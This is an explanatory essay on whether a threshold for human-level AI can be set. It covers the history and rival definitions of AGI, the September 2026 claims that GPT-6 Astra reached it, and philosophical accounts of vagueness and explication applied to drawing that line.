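# Defining human-level AI: whether a threshold can be set, and why "powerful AI" is proposed in place of AGI

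## What "AGI" and "human-level" mean, and what depends on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, learning and planning. Many writers also call this "human-level AI". METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among those that intend to build it. In September 2026, OpenAI's president suggested that OpenAI already had. There is no agreed way to check whether a system is AGI. Definitions differ over which people it has to match, at which tasks and by what margin, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

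### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "AGI" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. As METR quotes it, Gubrud's definition covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do the job of a human mind in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the same sentence without the words "industrial or military". This makes the definition sound more like psychology than it was, because Gubrud was writing about what happens when machines can replace people in factories and armies.

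The phrase reached AI research by another route. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", would be controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so".

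The editors wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs that can do only one thing, such as play chess or diagnose a disease. The futurist Ray Kurzweil already called the opposite of narrow AI "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked that term because its natural antonym, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the people who built a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel was lukewarm about "AGI" too. No real system is good at everything, so "general" overstates what a system can do, and "intelligence" has no settled meaning (Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of it).

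The definition in the Goertzel and Pennachin book doesn't mention human beings. It counted a system as an AGI if it had a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, could solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and could learn to solve problems unknown to it when its makers built it. The term originally described only how general a system was, which is a separate question from how able it was. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) could barely hold a conversation, yet people could ask them about nearly anything. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser's Scientific American article on how the term's meaning shifted.

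In that older sense, AGI has existed for some time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Most people who use the term today set a higher standard. They mean a machine as good as a person, so they have to decide which person to compare it with.

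### The definitions in use

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's earlier definition, it is based on the jobs a system can do.

Google DeepMind has defined AGI by abilities instead. In 2023 a group there that included Legg proposed five levels of AGI, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". A system at the second level, "Competent", does better than half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and one at the top level does better than all of them. The group rated the ChatGPT of that time "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled person. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, reserves the term "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a much stricter standard than "Competent".

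*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system should match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". For its own briefing, METR sets the bar at AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at the level of experts, including complicated projects that last months.

| Definition | Whom the system must match | At what | How much of it |
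|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "humans", not further specified | economically valuable work | most, and better than people do it |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | skilled adults | non-physical tasks | a wide range, better than half of those adults |
| Hassabis | people in general | cognitive abilities | the full range |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult | cognitive abilities | comparable breadth and skill |
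| METR | experts | non-physical work, long projects included | the vast majority |

Small differences in the table's wording change which systems qualify. A system can fail at many tasks and still meet a definition that says "most", but lacking a single human ability disqualifies it under one that says "the full range". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so the charter's wording includes physical labour, which METR's leaves out. A system with no body might therefore meet METR's definition while falling well short of the charter's. The choice of human comparison matters too, since a machine that has read the tax code can easily beat the average adult at tax law but would find it harder to beat a tax lawyer.

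Some people define AGI by its effects on the economy rather than by comparison with humans. METR mentions two such thresholds, $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world output. Both are easier to measure than intelligence. But a company can make $100 billion from a narrow product, and a very capable system might earn little if regulators block it or customers don't use it.

### From a definition to a test

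Most of these definitions can't be used as they stand to test whether a system qualifies. That requires an operational definition, which states what observations would show that something meets it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage offered something close to one. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. People can disagree with the list, but it is specific enough to make clear what they disagree about.

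A threshold is the point on one or more measures at which a system is said to qualify for a label. In DeepMind's levels, the measure is the share of skilled adults whom the system outperforms, and the thresholds include half of them for "Competent" and all of them for "Superhuman". People have to choose where to set these thresholds, because the data don't determine them.

The choice would matter less if machines improved evenly. Their abilities are jagged, meaning that a system can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others. A calculator is the extreme case, and a language model that writes good legal prose but loses track of a simple diagram would be a milder one. A teacher can often infer from a child's good algebra that the child's arithmetic is sound, but a jagged system's high score on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

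Another question is what exactly is being tested, because every model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, the research society that grew up around the term, reports that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on it with the test-makers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, harness included, since that is what people will use, but they admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

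### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios). Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra met the definition.

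Brockman did not specify which definition he meant. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". It is hard to see what evidence could count against a claim put that way.

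Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted without qualification that "AGI has arrived". Fox Business was among the major outlets that carried the statement (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recalls that he based the first, in March, on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. It also recalls an August earnings call on which he called the milestone senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Goertzel's circle would have called an intelligence limited to certain tasks narrow. Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells the chips used to train these systems. In the September post he noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000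 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were on the way. That interest is a reason to want a test, though it does not make the claim false.

The AGI Society looked for a definition, a test or a standard of evidence in both statements and found none. It added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Brockman instead offered a set of achievements. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would, filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets at superhuman speed, and the ARC-AGI-3 result. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 called Astra meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

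OpenAI maintains a more relevant benchmark, GDPval, which was built to measure performance on the economically valuable work its charter refers to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left it out. The omission doesn't undermine Astra's other scores, but it means that OpenAI announced the AGI era without reporting the result that bears most directly on its own definition.

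The experts who disagreed raised different objections. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought the claim was probably false. Walsh told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. It is reasonable to expect Astra's abilities to be uneven in this way, but finding such gaps would refute only a claim that it matches the "full range" of human abilities. The charter requires only "most", so Astra could fail at some things an eight-year-old can do and still meet its definition.

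Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubted that there was a claim to test. Johnson asked which humans another OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with which tools. Johnson finds the charter's definition no better, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society happens to reward. Johnson does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, arguing that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But that argument would leave the claim that Astra is not AGI equally unsupported.

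Two veterans of the original AGI community were unconvinced. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objected that today's systems need too much data and computation. In his view, a truly intelligent machine would learn better than people do from less. The table above doesn't include this kind of efficiency, so Bach could accept all of Astra's scores and still not call it AGI.

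Even some leaders of AI companies have come to dislike the term "AGI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes about "powerful AI" instead.

### What hangs on the line

Much depends on what "AGI" means, even though the term's main users disown it. Contracts are the clearest example. OpenAI and Microsoft once tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI, so they needed a way to tell when it had arrived. Company missions are less exact than contracts, but OpenAI's charter is built around AGI, and whether a mission has been achieved matters to staff, donors and courts.

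Forecasts also depend on where the line is drawn, though less visibly. Altman and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son had predicted AGI by 2030, while Brockman and Huang put it in 2026. They may disagree partly about how fast machines are improving and partly about what "AGI" means. Without stated definitions, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each.

According to Musser, the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Yet Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that markets barely reacted to Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, and that economists would look for the signal in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms that expect explosive growth want to borrow, so both push rates up. This test has the advantage of measuring the beliefs of investors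 with money at stake, but those beliefs are about growth and would not settle whether a machine matches a human mind.

Regulators had no formal part in the September claims. The American review that Brockman cited is voluntary and explicitly carries no power of preclearance, and Europe has no check before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). A much narrower threshold, the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework, did affect Astra's release. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release for extra safety testing once it judged that Astra might reach that threshold, and then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

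## Deciding whether there is a line to find or only a line to draw

Anyone who sets a threshold for AGI, or judges a claim that a system has crossed one, needs to know whether the boundary already exists, like the boiling point of water, or has to be chosen, like the legal age of adulthood. If it already exists, better tests should locate it more precisely. If it has to be chosen, a test can only apply the boundary somebody chose, and the debate is then about who chose it and why.

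Three separate difficulties make it hard to find a threshold for AGI. The term is vague, so there is no obvious point at which it starts to apply as systems steadily improve. Systems differ in many abilities at once, so it may be impossible to rank them in a single order. People also disagree about which abilities matter, and more measurement won't resolve that disagreement.

### A series of slightly better systems

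A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The standard example is "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one more never seems to make it one. By that reasoning, two grains are not a heap, nor are three, nor even a million. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and not at the other.

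AI development can produce such a series. Suppose a company saves 10,001 versions of a system, numbered 0 to 10,000, and tests them on 10,000 tasks that people can do. Version 0 can do none of them. Each later version can do everything the previous one could, plus one more task. Nobody would call version 0 AGI, and nearly everybody would call version 10,000 AGI. Yet it is hard to believe that one additional task, such as solving another crossword clue, turned a system that wasn't AGI into one that was.

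More testing wouldn't help here, because the test results are already complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a boy who may be obese. His mother can't tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index, and if she is still unsure she can consult a weight-for-height chart. He is an "absolute" borderline case only if no possible method could settle the question. Much of the doubt about GPT-6 Astra is ordinary uncertainty, because nobody has tested it on everything people can do. But even someone who knew exactly which tasks version 6,000 can do might not know whether to call it AGI.

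The obvious way out of the paradox is to deny the premise that one more task never makes a difference. In standard logic, denying it implies that some version is not AGI but the next one is. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this result.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that there really is a grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap, but that we can never know which grain it is. He says the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and nobody can survey all that use or work out where it puts the boundary. Williamson also argues that knowledge needs a margin for error. If version 6,000 were the first AGI, a person who called it AGI would be right only by luck, because they would have said the same of version 5,999.

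Even supporters of this theory grant that it sounds implausible. Critics complain that it explains one mystery with two more, since the hidden boundary depends in an unknowable way on patterns of use that nobody can fully know. The theory is even harder to believe for "AGI" than for "heap", because people have used "AGI" for only about 25 years and with openly conflicting definitions. It would be remarkable if that use had singled out one task in 10,000 as the boundary.

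The main rival theory, supervaluationism, treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrates this with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13. The definition doesn't cover 14, so there is no hidden fact about whether 14 is nice. People could complete the definition in several equally admissible ways that keep the existing rules. A sentence about a vague matter is true if it is true on every admissible completion, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

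Suppose it is acceptable to draw the line for AGI anywhere between 5,000 and 9,000 tasks. Version 3,000 is then definitely not AGI, version 9,500 definitely is, and there is no answer for version 7,000. The claim "there is a first version that is AGI" is true because it holds wherever the line is drawn, but it isn't true of any particular version that it is the first. Critics find this hard to accept because normally, if there is a first version, some particular version must be it. They also point out that the edges of the borderline region are blurred too, and ask why it should start at 5,000 rather than 4,999.

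Fine's theory still rules out some verdicts. He asks the reader to imagine a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words would make both apply. Similarly, if version 7,000 counts as AGI, then so does version 7,001, although neither case is settled. A judge who called version 7,000 AGI but denied the label to the stronger version 7,001 would be wrong on every admissible line.

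The two theories make little practical difference to someone designing a test, since no measurement will reveal a cut-off that is unknowable or doesn't exist. But both theories allow clear cases. We know that a pocket calculator is not AGI without having to settle the definition. So Rebecca Johnson's objection to the September claims, that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by, works only if Astra counts as AGI under some admissible definitions but not others.

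### Two systems with no common scale

In the example of the 10,001 versions, each version could do everything its predecessor could. Real systems are harder to rank because their abilities are uneven. Suppose system A succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 40% of planning tasks, while system B succeeds at 60% of programming tasks and 70% of planning tasks. It isn't clear which is closer to AGI.

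| How the two scores combine | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65 | 65 |
| Programming counts double | 73 | 63 |
| Planning counts double | 57 | 67 |
| Only the weaker score counts | 40 | 60 |

The scores give no reason to prefer any row of this table over the others. Similarly, two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and there may be no answer to which is redder. Until someone chooses weights, a typical collection of AI systems doesn't form a series, so we can't yet ask where in the series AGI begins.

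If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it scores at least as high however the tasks are weighted. The problem of choosing weights would therefore fade for a machine that equalled the best people at everything, since it would meet every comparison with humans in the table of definitions above. The problem is most serious for systems with abilities as uneven as today's.

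### Whether general intelligence supplies the scale

A natural reply is that intelligence already provides the weights. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common, and proposed that a single factor, g, lay behind this. Today g is usually measured as the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of those differences. Independently built test batteries give almost the same factor, and it helps predict education and job performance. Psychologists still argue about whether g is a real capacity that causes the scores or just a summary of them.

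Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the differences between models, far more than in people.

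Part of that figure comes from later models being better at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks rise together even if the abilities behind them are unrelated. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight-line trend to each benchmark and analysing how far each model fell above or below it, which brought the share down to 77%. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other should have a similar effect, and in those comparisons the share fell over time.

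| Models compared | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as scored | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to companies no longer building models in the same way. Up to early 2024 they mostly built larger models on more data, which improved everything together. Then some models began to reason at length before answering, while others specialized in code or relied on tools. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The two periods that show the clearest fall contain seven models each, and the last contains four, too few for a significance test. Where Krakauer could run such a test, by comparing the results with randomly shuffled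 scores, it confirmed the first component every time but never a second.

Krakauer also finds signs that models trade one ability against another, but his method would produce a similar average correlation without any trade-off. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. All five benchmarks count about equally towards that component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit elsewhere. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts, the average correlation between them is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

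The data show a strong general factor among AI models, though it may be weakening. That still doesn't give AGI a scale, because the factor describes how the models differ from one another. A task that every model fails completely doesn't contribute to it, however easy people find the task. The scale also doesn't include people. Krakauer's version runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the core set, to 100 for o1-preview, the strongest, and nothing in the calculation indicates where a human would fall. Even a perfect single scale would solve only the problem of many dimensions and leave the problem of the heap, which is that no point on the scale clearly marks where human-level AI begins.

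### Agreeing on the scores and not on the verdict

Two judges can accept the same complete set of test results for a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose the system can do most office jobs but needed vastly more examples than a person would to learn them. A judge who cares about whether machines can replace staff calls it AGI, while one who shares Joscha Bach's view that an intelligent machine would learn more from less does not. More test results may not bring them any closer, because they disagree about what should count as AGI.

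The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that certain concepts, including art and democracy, attract endless disputes of this kind. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) explains why with an imaginary sport that resembles skittles. The champions are the team that plays best, but there are no points or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and others rely on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions and try to win everyone else over to both the team and their idea of good bowling.

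Gallie lists conditions that produce such a dispute. People must use the word to credit something with a valued achievement, and the achievement must have several parts that people can reasonably rank in different orders. The achievement must also be open to change, so that new circumstances can reveal unforeseen merits. Each side must know that others use the word differently and must defend its own use against theirs.

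"AGI" fits these conditions well. Calling a system AGI is a compliment, human ability has many parts, and new machines keep changing what people find impressive. Gallie notes in a footnote that people who are only describing facts with many dimensions have no reason to insist on one description over another that is equally good. They start to insist when the description is also praise, which helps explain why the arguments persist. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both had something to gain from the praise, which is one reason a neutral list of Astra's scores would not have served the same purpose for them.

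Gallie's account doesn't fit AGI perfectly. He considers the objection that his teams aren't competing for the same title, and that people are using one word for both fast bowling and straight bowling. He answers that all the teams learned the game by imitating the same model, an earlier team or tradition whose authority they all accept, and came to value different things in it. For AGI, the shared model would be the human mind. Bach and a person who cares about office work can both claim to be following it. But a threshold of $100 billion in profits isn't based on that model, and neither is the original definition by Goertzel and Pennachin, which doesn't mention people. Those are different concepts with the same name, which is an easier problem to fix because speakers only have to say which one they mean.

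### From far away and from close up

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, offers an explanation in a 2026 essay for why researchers found "AGI" useful for so long despite these faults. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single point. The narrow AI programs of the early 2000s were so far from all of these ideas that it didn't matter which one a speaker meant. Today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so listeners now picture quite different things when they hear the term.

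Fine's theory describes the same change more exactly. When every existing system failed every admissible definition, "this is not AGI" was simply true, and nobody needed to choose between definitions. Now the same machine can meet some definitions and fail others. Toner attributes the extent of this disagreement to jaggedness. If machines had advanced evenly, as a child does on the way to a doctorate, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

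Toner concludes that people should drop the term "AGI" and name the specific milestone they care about. She still accepts "superintelligence" for machines far beyond today's because it remains distant, though she admits that it also lacks a clear boundary. By her own argument, that term will also stop being useful as systems approach it.

A word that becomes ambiguous in this way may still have been useful before. Drivers going from Madrid to Paris can follow signs to Paris for most of the way, but once they reach the ring road, they need an address to know which exit to take. Toner would agree, since she thinks the term had "a good run". The comparison is a stronger reply to harsher critics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes one who calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". The comparison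 may understate the remaining distance, though, because all the addresses in Paris are within a short drive of each other, while machines might meet two definitions of AGI many years apart.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, which lets researchers avoid discussing what they are trying to build and for whom. It also makes weak science easier, because an experiment can't count against a claim that nobody has specified. And it makes choices about values look like technical ones. OpenAI's charter, for example, measures progress by economic value, and it is far from obvious that this should guide a whole field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to include more people from outside the field in choosing them.

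Blili-Hamelin and colleagues set out the strongest reply to their own argument, which is that the problems they raise call for a better definition of AGI. DeepMind's levels of AGI already go some way towards one. They replace a single threshold with several grades, and a public body could attach particular risks to each grade, much as the levels of driving automation do for cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that escapes their criticisms. They answer that people want AGI as a goal because it promises one grand vision, which conflicts with having many specific aims, and that the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

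The point about hype is hard to dismiss after September 2026. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and as open to dispute. Their argument also leaves a practical problem unsolved, because even if the field gives up AGI as its goal, the parties to a contract that mentions AGI still need to know when the clause applies.

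### Drawing a line for a purpose

Vague words cause little trouble until something depends on their meaning. Williamson (2016) imagines a local council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. The accused denies that it was a heap, so a large fine may depend on what the word means. A sensible council would avoid the problem by stating in advance how much sand it will treat as a heap.

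The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of repair explication. Explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, describes four standards for judging the new concept. It should be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve the same uses, fruitful, and as simple as the other three standards allow. Similarity doesn't require agreement on every case. For example, ordinary speech counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped doing so because the new grouping was more useful for their work.

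Astronomers did something similar in 2006. They had found several objects that resembled the known planets but had no binding definition of "planet" to settle what to call them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts how the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto failed the last requirement, and the other eight planets kept their status. Astronomers could observe that Pluto had not cleared its orbit, but they had to decide whether that should matter.

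The age of majority works the same way. No one becomes mature overnight, and a speaker can't make the word "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. But a legislature can adopt that meaning for its own purposes. It doesn't have to prove that people change on their eighteenth birthday, because it never claimed that they do. The choice of eighteen over seventeen and a half is arbitrary, but the legislature does have to defend putting the line near eighteen rather than near four or fifty.

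A threshold for AGI can be set by agreement. Two companies might agree that, for their contract, a system qualifies once it completes 80% of a listed set of tasks as well as a typical professional. They wouldn't need to believe that a system at 79% is a different kind of thing. A test could show that a system had crossed their line, but not that AGI really begins there. Carnap allowed the same word to have several explications, or more exact definitions, so a regulator who wants early warning could set a lower line than an economist who wants to date a change in the labour market, without either being mistaken.

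An explication can also be partial. Carnap liked the philosopher Arne Naess's suggestion that one expression is more precise than another if it rules out some of the readings the other allows and adds none. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with "a well-educated adult", which by that standard is more precise than the "humans" in OpenAI's charter, even though people can still argue about who is well educated.

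The ordinary-language philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the problem people had with it. Carnap answered that many such problems come from unclear wording, so a clearer question may leave nothing out. Both have a point about AGI. Knowing that a machine passed 80% of the items on a list is enough to decide whether a payment that depends on it is due, but is little help in judging whether the machine has a mind like ours. If a company meets its own stipulated threshold and announces that it has built AGI without giving its definition, the public will take this as the older, larger claim.

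An age threshold such as eighteen is easy to check from a birth certificate and, unlike a test score, can't be reached sooner by practising. AI companies, as Krakauer notes, tune their models to known benchmarks, so a system can reach a stipulated score without gaining the ability the score was supposed to indicate.

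## Choosing the people, the tasks and the system to compare

A contract that requires a system to match human cognitive abilities would also have to specify which humans and which abilities, what counts as part of the system, and how often, how fast and how cheaply it must succeed. Researchers and companies have proposed answers to all of these questions, and their answers lead to very different thresholds.

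### Which people

The typical adult is a natural place to start. Shane Legg has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and now calls such a machine "Minimal AGI". We regard nearly every adult as generally intelligent, including those who never learned calculus, so it would be odd to refuse the label to a machine that can do everything they can.

Comparing a machine with a typical adult works poorly for tasks that most people never learn. A typical adult can't translate Finnish or read an X-ray, so a machine can beat that adult while doing both badly. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with adults who finished upper secondary school, and Hendrycks and colleagues with a "well-educated adult". Requiring more schooling helps only a little, because a literature graduate can't read an X-ray either.

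The alternative is to compare the system, task by task, with people who have the relevant skill. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind proposal that introduced graded thresholds, takes this approach. It would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, the system's X-ray readings would be compared with those of people trained to read X-rays.

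This makes each comparison fairer, but the "human" that the system has to match is now a composite of many specialists. No one person is an average radiologist, an average Finnish translator and an average tax lawyer. A machine that equals the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would have a wider range of skills than any person, even if it excelled at none of them.

METR's briefing goes further and uses experts as the comparison. That standard suits a company deciding whether to hand over to AI the projects that only its best engineers can manage. It suits an economist less well, because most people below their profession's median keep their jobs, and machines could replace many workers long before they matched the experts.

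Demis Hassabis sets the highest standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". "Humans" here means the species, so an ability counts even if only one person has ever shown it. In that spirit, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

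The cut-off date matters because the training data of today's models already includes the theory. Physicists can check the answer. But nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test, so it is a poor way to find out whether a machine matches a person. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a modern model, and the system might fail for lack of training data. Success would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity, but it would not test other human abilities.

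Legg and Hassabis rely on different ideas of what makes people general, and Goldfeder and colleagues think writers often confuse the two. One is the broad everyday competence of a single educated person, who can plan, move about and think abstractly. The other is the ability of people as a group to specialize in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both. They argue that we call Magnus Carlsen good at chess only because the rest of us are so bad at it. He may be the best human player in history, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily.

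Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in a theoretical sense, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the word "general" than to the comparison with people. A threshold requires only that testers can measure human performance, and they can measure Carlsen's even if it is weak compared with a computer's.

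### DeepMind's two-way grid

Morris and colleagues sort systems by depth (how well they perform compared with people) and breadth (the range of tasks at which they perform that well). Level 0, below the five levels in the table, is for things that aren't AI, such as calculator software.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
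| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 "Emerging" overall. The chatbots were already "Competent" at short essays and simple programming, but they were only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

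The grid also makes it easier to see how much existing definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues assign Level 1 to the claim that the language models of 2023 were AGI, Level 2 to Legg's definition and Level 4 to the one in OpenAI's charter. People who mean different things by "AGI" could report the level instead.

DeepMind's grid has five grades of performance but only two of breadth, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in five levels, according to how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. The objection is fair, because a system that can do half of all office work and one that can do nearly all of it would have very different effects, yet both could count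 as "general".

### Which tasks, and how many of them

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether a system must be able to do anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They dismiss "anything at all" as impossible, because no single learning method works best on every problem and a system with finite resources can't become good at infinitely many things. Most proposals therefore keep to what humans do, but they differ on how to treat physical work and economic value.

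Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks. Robots lag behind language models, and most definitions already concentrate on cognitive work. They accept that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world, but the lack of one would then show up in its cognitive scores. A narrower list of tasks is also much easier to test. However, anyone who wants to know when machines can do most jobs has to include physical tasks, because so many jobs are partly physical.

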